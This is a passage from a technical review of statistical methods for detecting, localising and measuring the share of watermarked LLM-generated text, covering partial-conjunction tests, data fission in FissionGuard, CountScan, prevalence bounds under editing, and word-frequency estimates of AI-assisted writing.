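For example, ten documents might have scores of 4.0, 3.5, 0.2, −0.3, 0.5, −0.8, 0.1, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3. They add up to 7.7, so the full pool has $Z = 2.43$ and a p-value of 0.007. To test whether more than a fifth of the documents carry the signal, the analyst removes the two highest scores. The other eight add up to 0.2, which gives $Z_2 = 0.07$ and a p-value of 0.47. The pool contains a signal, but there is no evidence that it extends beyond two documents.

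The Stouffer version doesn't establish that even two of the scores carry a signal. With only the 4.0 removed, $Z_1$ is 1.23 and the p-value is 0.11, because eight unremarkable scores dilute the 3.5. The Bonferroni version multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by nine, which gives 0.002.

Removing the highest score can also reverse a comparison between two pools. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, compare two sets of five studies. The first set has p-values between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-6}$. The second has one p-value of $10^{-200}$ and four between 0.4 and 0.7. Under Stouffer's method, the second set is stronger evidence. Without the highest score in each set, $Z_1$ is 10.8 for the first and −0.3 for the second.

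The test is valid at the 5% level. If the null is true, at least $n-b$ contributors carry no signal. The Stouffer Z of any fixed group of $n-b$ of them is standard normal, so it exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. The $n-b$ lowest scores in the pool can't add up to more than this group's scores, so $Z_b$ exceeds 1.645 at most 5% of the time, however high the carriers' scores are.

The test's false-positive rate is usually well below 5%. Liang, Zhang and Janson explain in *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning* (2022) that it reaches 5% only if exactly $b$ contributors carry the signal and their scores are infinitely high. Otherwise the analyst also removes some signal-free scores that were high by chance, so the remaining scores have a negative average. In a pool of 100 documents with no carriers, removing the top 25 gives an expected $Z_b$ of about −3.7.

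This caution reduces the test's power. Suppose half of 100 documents carry a signal that raises their average score to 1. The ordinary Stouffer Z averages 5, but the test for whether more than a quarter of the documents carry a signal rejects only about 7% of the time. If the signal raises the average score to 2 instead, the test rejects about 97% of the time.

Very weak signals are worse still, because a larger pool doesn't help. If every document averages $\mu$, the lowest three quarters of the scores average about $\mu - 0.42$. With $\mu = 0.3$, that average is negative, so $Z_b$ falls as the pool grows, even though every document carries the signal. A claim that more than half of the documents carry the signal requires $\mu$ above 0.8. Liang and colleagues' own test adjusts for the sizes of the scores it sets aside, and is only slightly conservative when the scores are independent and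 normal. It gains the most where signals are weak.

### Splitting each score with added noise

The test also requires the analyst to choose the contributors without looking at their scores. That is awkward for a long text, where the obvious way to find a watermarked passage is to look for high scores. Wei, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FissionGuard*, give a simple example of what goes wrong. Suppose a detector reads the p-values of unmarked tokens one at a time and stops at the first one that is at most $h$. That p-value is no longer uniform between 0 and 1, because it can only lie between 0 and $h$:

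$$P(p \le x \mid \text{stopped}) = \frac{x}{h} \quad \text{for } x \le h$$

With $h = 0.1$, half of these p-values are at most 0.05, ten times as many as there should be. Wei and colleagues simulated a detector that searched for passages and reported all it found without testing them on separate evidence. Its false discovery rate was 17% to 22% for the weakest possible claim, that a passage contains any watermark at all.

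An obvious remedy is to search with the odd-numbered tokens and test with the even-numbered ones. FissionGuard instead uses data fission, a technique that Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, developed for splitting a single observation into two parts. For each token, the detector draws a standard normal random number $V$ and calculates two new scores from the token's z-score:

$$z^{\text{search}} = \frac{z + V}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z^{\text{test}} = \frac{z - V}{\sqrt{2}}$$

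If $z = 2$ and $V = 0.5$, the search score is 1.77 and the test score is 1.06. (The detector can also divide the evidence unequally, but Wei and colleagues used equal parts.)

For an unmarked token, $z$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables, so both new scores are standard normal too. Their covariance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z) - \mathrm{Var}(V)}{2} = \frac{1 - 1}{2} = 0$$

and because they are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. A high search score may come from a high $z$ or a high $V$. The two possibilities push the test score in opposite directions and exactly cancel, so the search reveals nothing about the test score of an unmarked token.

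Because of the noise, a watermarked token with an average score of $\mu$ has an average test score of only $0.71\mu$, so detecting a watermark takes about twice as many tokens as an unsplit test of a passage chosen in advance. Splitting by odd and even tokens requires about the same number.

Fission has an advantage over the odd-even split when the claim is that more than a set share of the tokens is watermarked. If the claim is more than a quarter of a 200-token passage, the test has to allow for 50 watermarked tokens. With fission, it removes the 50 highest of 200 scores. With the odd-even split, all 50 could be even-numbered, so it has to remove 50 of its 100 scores. For a claim of more than half, it has to remove all 100. A random split might require removing fewer, since it would rarely put all the watermarked tokens in one half, so comparisons with the odd-even split may overstate fission's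 advantage.

### From a search to a reported passage

FissionGuard processes the text in order and makes its decisions as the tokens arrive.

1. It calculates each token's z-score from the secret key and splits it into a search score and a test score.
2. After each token, it pools the last 64, 128 and 256 search scores with Stouffer's method. A p-value of at most 0.01 raises an alarm, which fixes the end of a candidate passage.
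3. It considers passages of 32 to 256 tokens with that end and picks the one whose search scores have the highest Stouffer Z.
4. It looks at the passage's test scores, removes the highest quarter of them, and pools the rest.
5. It reports the passage if the p-value is below a limit set by SAFFRON, a procedure for running many tests in sequence. The limit starts at about 0.011 and depends on the results so far.
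6. It starts a new search at the next token, whether or not it reported the passage.

Wei and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most 10%, or whatever limit the user chooses. A false discovery is a reported passage of which no more than a quarter is watermarked. The guarantee holds for a text of any fixed length. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) selects single tokens instead, and its guarantee is only approximate for finite texts. The proof for FissionGuard treats all the search scores as known, which fixes the candidate passages. The test scores of the unmarked tokens are still independent standard normal variables, so the proof of the partial-conjunction test applies to each passage. The watermarked tokens' scores may depend on one another in any way.

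For this to work, the key's random numbers at unmarked positions must be independent of one another and play no part in producing the text. The user must also choose the share and the length of text to monitor in advance. Trying several shares and reporting the most striking result would need a different proof.

Repeated phrases would break the independence, as they do for other watermarks. In the experiments, the random numbers also depended on each token's position, so a repeated phrase got new ones. But deleting one word would then shift all the later positions, and the detector would miss the watermark after that point unless it tried other alignments.

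Editing can also change the scores of unmarked tokens. *Detecting Is Not Counting* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a model that picks whichever of two equally likely words has the higher random number. If an editor swaps in the other word, its number is the lower of the two, so its p-value is at most 0.05 only 0.25% of the time. Such edits make the scores too low, which should make false discoveries rarer. But the scores no longer have a variance of 1, so the search and test scores aren't independent and Wei and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case.

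### Results on Mistral and Qwen

Wei and colleagues first checked the partial-conjunction test on fixed passages of 128 simulated tokens, of which at most a quarter were watermarked. At the 10% level, an ordinary Stouffer test rejected up to 100% of the time, correctly detecting a watermark but not measuring its share. The partial-conjunction test rejected at most 0.9% of the time. When they made the allowed tokens' scores arbitrarily high, its rejection rate rose to between 9.4% and 10.3%, as the theory predicts.

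They then generated 4,096-token texts with Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, 100 per model in each of four layouts. In one layout, every token in the watermarked regions carried the watermark. In the other three, 75% of the tokens in each region did, either at random positions, on both sides of a gap, or in alternating blocks. The rest of the text was unmarked.

The researchers compared FissionGuard with the odd-even split and two simpler methods. "Search only" reports every passage the search finds, using the unsplit scores. The e-process method accumulates evidence until there is enough, then reports everything since its last report. It was designed to detect a watermark, not to measure its share. In the table, coverage is the fraction of all watermarked tokens that lie in reported passages, and purity is the fraction of reported tokens that are watermarked. The ranges cover both models and all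 four layouts when the claim is that more than a quarter of a passage is watermarked.

| Method | False discovery rate | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FissionGuard | 0.2% to 0.7% | 93% to 98% | 71% to 95% |
| Odd-even split | 0% | 85% to 97% | 72% to 97% |
| Search only | 18% to 37% | nearly 100% | 51% to 83% |
| e-process | 16% to 27% | 100% | 20% to 62% |

FissionGuard reported 89% to 97% of its candidate passages that were more than a quarter watermarked, compared with 74% to 94% for the odd-even split. Its lowest purity was 71%, but only 75% of the tokens in those regions carried the watermark. It reported no passages in 100 texts without a watermark.

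Requiring a larger share raises purity and lowers coverage. The next table shows this for simulated tokens in two of the layouts, with 75% of each region watermarked.

| Claimed share | Solid block: coverage | Solid block: purity | Random: coverage | Random: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 99% | 87% | 97% | 68% |
| More than 25% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 73% |
| More than 50% | 87% | 98% | 0.3% | 83% |

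In the solid layout, the detector can pick a passage that is almost entirely watermarked, so plenty of signal remains after it removes half the scores. With scattered marks, no long passage is much more than 75% watermarked, and the remaining signal is too weak. A stronger simulated watermark raised coverage in that cell from 0.3% to 61%. The odd-even split reported nothing at 50%, as expected from the number of scores it has to remove.

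The results on generated text probably overstate how well FissionGuard would do in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 1.5 for Mistral and 2.0 for Qwen. High temperatures strengthen the watermark and reduce repetition but tend to make text less coherent. At a temperature of 1.2, coverage in the solid layout fell to 70% for Mistral and 7% for Qwen. The researchers had also used these texts while developing the method, so the results aren't from a fresh test set.

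Chen tested FissionGuard on text from a smaller Qwen model at a temperature of 1, where it covered 70% of the watermarked tokens. After another model paraphrased 30% of the sentences, FissionGuard covered 50% of the watermarked tokens that survived.

### Bounds for passages chosen afterwards

Chen's own method, CountScan, covered 92% before the paraphrasing and 84% after it, though with lower purity. It calculates a minimum number of watermarked tokens for every passage in the text, and there is a 95% probability that all of these minimums are correct at once. A reader can therefore choose any passage after seeing the results without weakening that guarantee. CountScan needs no added noise, but it must meet a stricter threshold because it checks so many passages.

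In *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of guarantee to any set of tokens. They also split each score in two without adding noise. If a score is standard normal, its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever its size, so they use the sizes to find where watermarked tokens seem to cluster and keep the signs for the test.

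They tried this on a 5,454-token document that mixed excerpts from a published report with lightly edited output from a language model. The watermark survived in 2,008 tokens, and the method gave a lower bound of 869. For three passages that an algorithm selected by their scores, 1,868 tokens in total, the pooled lower bound was 674. Adding up separate lower bounds for the three passages gave only 273, so pooling helps here too, for the same reason as in an ordinary Stouffer test.

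Some shares are impossible to establish from the text and the key. Chen considers a writer who has a draft and asks an assistant for suggestions. If the assistant would have suggested the draft's own word half the time, a high score at that position doesn't show that the writer asked for a suggestion. In Chen's model with one suggestion per position, if 60% of the words in the text match suggestions the writer received, no valid method can guarantee a minimum above 20%. If the writer can request two different suggestions per position, the guaranteed minimum drops to zero.

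### Applying the test to documents

The partial-conjunction test works for documents without any change. If the auditor fixed the pool in advance, fission is unnecessary and all the evidence can go into the test. But a document with one watermarked paragraph counts as a carrier, so finding that more than a quarter of the documents are carriers doesn't imply that more than a quarter of the text is watermarked.

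Fission is useful if the auditor uses the scores to choose the pool, for example by looking for the author or folder with the highest scores. The auditor would need to draw the noise once and record it, because redrawing it until the test rejects would bring back the selection problem.

The null distribution matters more for documents than it does in FissionGuard, where the watermark's design supplies it. Leiner and colleagues name this as a key limitation of fission: the guarantees require the correct distribution of the errors. For normal scores, *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) notes that the analyst has to know their spread. If signal-free scores have a standard deviation of $s$ instead of 1, their search and test scores have a correlation of

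$$\frac{s^2 - 1}{s^2 + 1}$$

With $s = 1.29$, the spread Efron found in the protein data, the correlation is 0.25. If an auditor picks 100 signal-free documents whose search scores average 1, their test scores are expected to average 0.25, which gives an expected Stouffer Z of 2.5. For the OLMo 2 scores with a standard deviation of 3.2, the correlation would be 0.82, and the split would give almost no protection.

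Scores from counts, such as green tokens in short texts, aren't normally distributed. In *Discussion of "Data fission"*, Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024) point out that Leiner and colleagues gave independent splits only for normal and Poisson data, and describe ways to split many other distributions.

An error in the mean can also cause false positives after the test removes the highest scores. Suppose a quarter of 1,000 documents carry a very strong watermark and the rest average 0.1 instead of 0. The test for more than a quarter then removes all the carriers, but the error adds $0.1\sqrt{750}$, or 2.7, to $Z_b$, so the test wrongly rejects about 86% of the time. With no carriers in the pool, the same error would do no harm, because removing the highest 250 scores lowers $Z_b$ by far more than 2.7. A check on clean documents alone would therefore not reveal the problem.

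Documents that share phrases or a calibration sample have correlated scores, which the Stouffer version doesn't allow for. Wang and Owen's proof holds under any dependence if the rule for pooling the remaining p-values does too, so an auditor could use Bonferroni's rule instead, though it has less power against weak signals. For fission, the auditor can split the scores of documents known to be clean and measure the correlation between the two parts. With 1,000 such documents, a correlation of 0.25 would be about eight standard errors from zero.

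## Measuring what share of a corpus is watermarked

A partial-conjunction test can show that more than a quarter of the submissions to a journal are watermarked, but it can't determine whether the share is 30% or 90%. The pooled score can't either, because it depends only on the total of the scores. If the scores average 0.3, the share $\varepsilon$ could be 10% with a signal of 3, or 100% with a signal of 0.3.

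Users edit generated text, which can weaken the watermark, so knowing the strength of an unedited watermark isn't enough to estimate the share of watermarked documents. If unedited watermarked documents have an average z-score of 3, a corpus average of 0.3 could mean that 10% of documents are watermarked and unedited, or that 40% are watermarked and editing has removed three quarters of their signal.

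Counting the documents that a detector flags can also be misleading. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang et al., 2026) gives the example of a million documents of which 0.1% are watermarked. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag about 1,900 documents, almost twice the true number. An auditor can subtract the expected false positives, but usually doesn't know how many edited documents the detector missed.

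### A watermark designed for counting

One solution is to give every watermarked text the same known signal. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, do this with whole answers instead of tokens. The model writes an answer, and a secret key makes it green or red, for example with equal probability. The generator always returns a green answer. In one version, it returns a red answer 37% of the time and otherwise tries again. About 73% of watermarked answers are then green, compared with 50% of other texts. If a fraction $H$ of a corpus is green, the estimated share is

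$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{H - 0.50}{0.73 - 0.50}$$

For example, a corpus that is 55% green has an estimated share of 22%. A single text reveals little about its origin because Han and Hashimoto want to protect users' privacy. In their tests on mixtures of 2,000 texts, the bias averaged 0.4 percentage points, and 90% of the estimates fell in a band about 14 points wide.

Changing one word gives an answer a new random colour, so if users edited half of the watermarked answers, the estimate would be about half the true share. Predictable answers cause another error, because trying again doesn't help if the model keeps writing the same red answer. Collecting more texts may not remove this error.

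### Why the share could be 100%

Ye (2026), in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, studies the more common green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks and lets each document have a different, unknown amount of editing. Ye aims to bound, from below and above, the share of documents that came from one provider's watermarked model. Text from other models counts as human because it doesn't match the provider's key. Android Authority quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that its key for the watermark in Claude's text can't show whether a different AI wrote a text.

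Ye starts from a two-groups model of the documents' p-values. Human documents have uniform p-values, so a fraction $t$ of them fall at or below any threshold $t$. Let $G(t)$ be the corresponding fraction for documents from the watermarked model. For the whole corpus, the fraction is

$$F(t) = (1-\varepsilon)\,t + \varepsilon\,G(t)$$

The auditor can measure $F$ but doesn't know $\varepsilon$ or $G$. Since $G(t)$ can't exceed 1,

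$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{F(t) - t}{1 - t}$$

Suppose 14% of the documents have p-values of at most 0.05. If we ignore sampling error, at least (0.14 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 9.5%, of the corpus came from the model.

Without further assumptions, the upper bound on the watermarked share is 100%. Heavy editing can remove a watermark completely, and the document's p-value is then uniformly distributed, like that of a human-written document. Any of the other documents could have been watermarked and then edited this way.

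### Limits on editing and predictability

To get a lower upper bound, Ye assumes three limits, which the paper calls budgets:

- At least a certain fraction of the scored positions, such as 30%, keep their watermark signal.
- Editors replace at most a certain fraction of tokens while leaving the tokens just before them unchanged.
- The model never gives any token more than a certain probability, such as 80%.

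The last limit is necessary because even unedited text would have no signal if every token were certain.

Without replaced tokens, the hardest document to detect within these limits keeps only 30% of its signal, and the model always chose between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Ye calculates the probability $h(t)$ that such a document has a p-value of at most $t$. Any other document within the limits has at least that probability, so $G(t) \ge h(t)$ and

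$$\varepsilon \le \frac{F(t) - t}{h(t) - t}$$

For Gumbel-max documents with 200 scored tokens, $h(0.05)$ is about 0.433, so the upper bound in the example above is 0.09/0.383, or 23.5%. If the model may give a token a probability of up to 90%, $h(0.05)$ falls to 0.26 and the upper bound rises to 43%.

The lower bound needs only a correct null distribution, but the upper bound also depends on limits that the auditor can't estimate from the corpus, so Ye recommends reporting the upper bound for a range of limits.

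If the assumed limit on token probability is wrong, the upper bound can be far too low. In simulations with a true share of 20%, Ye assumed that no token had a probability above 80%, although the most likely token always had 90%. When a single alternative had the other 10%, the upper bound averaged 11% and was below the true share in all 100 runs. When nine alternatives shared the 10%, the interval contained the true share in 99 runs, because an unlikely token gives strong evidence of the watermark when the model picks it. The assumption is therefore most dangerous for text such as code and templates, where the model often has only one or two plausible choices.

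### Replaced words can score below human text

Ye shows that any replacement token in a Gumbel-max text tends to score low if the editor leaves the preceding tokens alone. In Chen's example with two equally likely words, the replacement had the lower of the two random numbers. Researchers often instead treat an edited token as human-written, with an average z-score of zero.

Ye's detector gives a word with random number $u$ a score of $-\ln(1-u)$. On human text, these scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1. When two words are equally likely, the one the generator chooses scores 1.5 on average and the other scores 0.5. Swapping the chosen word for the other therefore moves the expected score from half a standard deviation above the human mean to half a standard deviation below it.

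This can make a whole document score below zero. Suppose the random numbers depend on the previous three tokens, and an editor replaces every fourth token. Each replacement follows three original tokens, so it scores low. The three tokens after it get fresh random numbers because their context has changed, so they carry no signal. If every position had two equally likely words, a 200-token document would have an expected z-score of

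$$\frac{50 \times (-0.5)}{\sqrt{200}} \approx -1.8$$

An unedited document of the same length would have an expected score of 7.1. Four edited documents and one unedited document therefore have an expected Stouffer Z of zero, although all five came from the watermarked model. Fisher's method would still easily detect the unedited one.

Ye's minimum of 30% surviving signal rules out such extreme editing, but milder replacements still reduce the total. With green lists, replacements may raise or lower the total, because a replacement can be more or less likely to be green than a human-written token. If half the vocabulary is green and no token has a probability above 80%, Ye's lower limit on the chance that a replacement is green is 14%, compared with 50% for human text. With at least 30% of the signal surviving, the upper bound for this watermark reaches 100% once the auditor allows for replacements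 at about 13% of positions.

### Results with two small models

Ye tested the method on two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Qwen3-1.7B, using both watermarks with each. The models continued the openings of web pages, and Ye applied several kinds of simulated editing to the continuations. Each test corpus contained 2,000 documents, of which exactly 5% or 20% came from the watermarked model and the rest were human-written web pages. The table gives the average bounds for a true share of 20%, assuming at least 30% surviving signal, no token above 80% and no replacements in place. The ranges cover both models and both watermarks.

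| Editing | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits, varying amounts | 14% to 15% | 37% to 41% |
| Plausible replacements in place | 13% to 14% | 38% to 40% |
| Heavy random edits | 13% to 14% | 36% to 40% |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 2% to 11% | 27% to 36% |

For random edits, the typical interval was about 14% to 38%. An auditor could rule out that most of the corpus came from the model, but couldn't tell whether the share was nearer 15% or 35%. Allowing for replacements at 5% of positions raised the upper bound for the corpora with replacements to between 46% and 56%.

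Part of this width is an allowance for sampling error. With $J$ thresholds and $N$ documents of similar length, Ye's 95% interval allows for an error in $F$ of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2J/0.05)}{2N}}$$

With twelve thresholds and 2,000 documents, this is 0.039. It would widen the earlier example's interval from 9.5%–23.5% to about 5%–34%.

Every interval contained the true share in all 200 corpora for each combination of settings. In an earlier version of the experiment, correcting the detection count only for false positives was also quite accurate, giving 4.7% to 5.1% for a true share of 5%, and 48% to 50% for a true share of 50%. The count missed few watermarked documents because the random edits had left most of them detectable, but an auditor of real documents wouldn't know whether this was the case.

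The assumption about predictability often failed for individual tokens. At between 10% and 19% of the scored positions, the most likely token had a probability above 90%. The documents as a whole still met or nearly met the detectability requirement, except after paraphrasing. Neither model was trained to follow instructions, and Ye notes that instruction-tuned models tend to write more predictable text, which would make the watermark harder to detect.

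The method also depends on human documents having uniform p-values. Ye checked this with 12,000 human-written web pages and three keys, although only two of the four combinations of model and watermark used all three keys. At each of the twelve thresholds, the measured fraction was within 1.1 percentage points of the expected one, and none of the eight tests found a significant departure from uniformity after correction for multiple testing.

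An earlier batch of 4,000 pages had given a worse result. One combination of model and watermark departed from uniformity by 2.5 percentage points. With those pages and a narrower type of interval, only 72% of intervals contained the true share of 5%. With the new pages, the same key and type of interval captured the true share 99.5% of the time. Ye can't tell whether the first batch was unlucky or contained a different mix of text. Three keys are also too few to show how much the null distribution typically varies between keys.

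### When a one-point error matters

To see what a small error in the null distribution would do, Ye simulated human documents whose p-values had the distribution

$$H(t) = t - 4\eta\,t(1-t)$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, 49% of human p-values are at most 0.5, instead of 50%. This deviation is about as large as the biggest one in the 12,000 web pages. The watermarked documents were as hard to detect as the limits allowed. The table shows how often the interval contained a true share of 5% when Ye assumed a uniform null.

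| Largest null error | 2,000 documents | 20,000 documents | 100,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 96.5% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 71.5% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 96.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

An error of 0.01 in the null did almost no harm with 2,000 documents, but with 100,000 every interval missed the true share. The larger corpus did better when the true share was 20%, but only 26% of its intervals contained that share. This happens because the allowance for sampling error falls from 0.039 to 0.006 as the corpus grows, while the error in the null stays at 0.01. The error in these tests produces too few small p-values, which makes the upper bound too low. An equal error in the other direction makes the lower bound too high, and only 10% of intervals from the largest corpus then contained a true share of 5%.

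A Stouffer test could still be unsafe at 2,000 documents, despite the good result there. An error of this size changes the average z-score by about 0.023, which shifts the pooled $Z$ by 1.0 with 2,000 documents and by 7.1 with 100,000. If the shift is upward and nothing is watermarked, a nominal 5% test on 2,000 documents has a false-positive rate of about 26%. Ye's interval tolerates the error because it is much less precise.

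Ye's remedy is to measure the null distribution on a separate sample of human documents and allow for the uncertainty in that measurement. In theory, the resulting interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, and it did so in every simulated setting Ye reports that the theory covers. The interval is also wider, as the averages for 100,000 documents and a correct uniform null show.

| Null distribution | True share 5% | True share 20% |
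|---|---|---|
| Assumed uniform | 3.4% to 6.1% | 17.0% to 21.5% |
| Measured on 40,000 documents | 2.2% to 7.4% | 15.3% to 22.7% |
| Measured on 4,000 documents | 0.4% to 9.5% | 12.9% to 24.7% |

With 4,000 reference documents, the interval for a 5% share is more than three times as wide as with the assumed null. The reference documents must also resemble the human part of the corpus and be scored with the same key, which is hard to arrange when the corpus mixes many kinds of writing.

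Measuring the null distribution doesn't correct wrong assumptions about editing. Detection rates for paraphrased green-list documents fell below Ye's limits by up to 18 percentage points at one threshold. The intervals still contained the true share with 2,000 documents, but Ye didn't test larger corpora of paraphrased text, where the smaller allowance for sampling error might not cover this discrepancy.

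### Estimates without a watermark

Most text has no watermark that an outside researcher can test, so earlier studies used word frequencies. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo et al., 2024) modelled peer reviews as a mixture of human and AI-generated text. The researchers estimated the human word frequencies from reviews written before ChatGPT and the AI frequencies from reviews they had generated with AI. They estimated that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release.

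The null distribution here is estimated from human writing, which changes over time. For three of the conferences, the same method gave estimates of 1.6% to 2.4% for reviews from before ChatGPT, when the true share should have been about zero. The error can be much larger with an older baseline. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained the method on scientific abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020. The method attributed 15.1% of the sentences to AI.

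The AI half of the mixture is uncertain too, because it depends on the models and prompts that researchers use to generate examples. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point to two studies that estimated shares of 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts. Their own method avoids generating examples. If $q$ is the fraction of papers that contain certain words common in AI-generated text, and $p$ is the fraction that would contain them without AI, the share of AI-assisted papers is at least

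$$\frac{q - p}{1 - p}$$

This is Ye's lower bound with $p$ in place of the threshold $t$. For instance, in December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%, so AI had helped with at least 25% of them. Using a large set of words, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of papers that month had some AI assistance.

A watermark's design determines $t$, whereas the $p$ in Ye's bound is a projection from papers published between 2018 and 2022. The bound is sensitive to that projection when the set of words is large. If 99% of papers contain at least one of the words and the projected human rate is 90%, the bound is 90%. If the human rate has actually risen to 95%, perhaps because people have picked up the vocabulary from AI-generated text, the correct bound is 80%.
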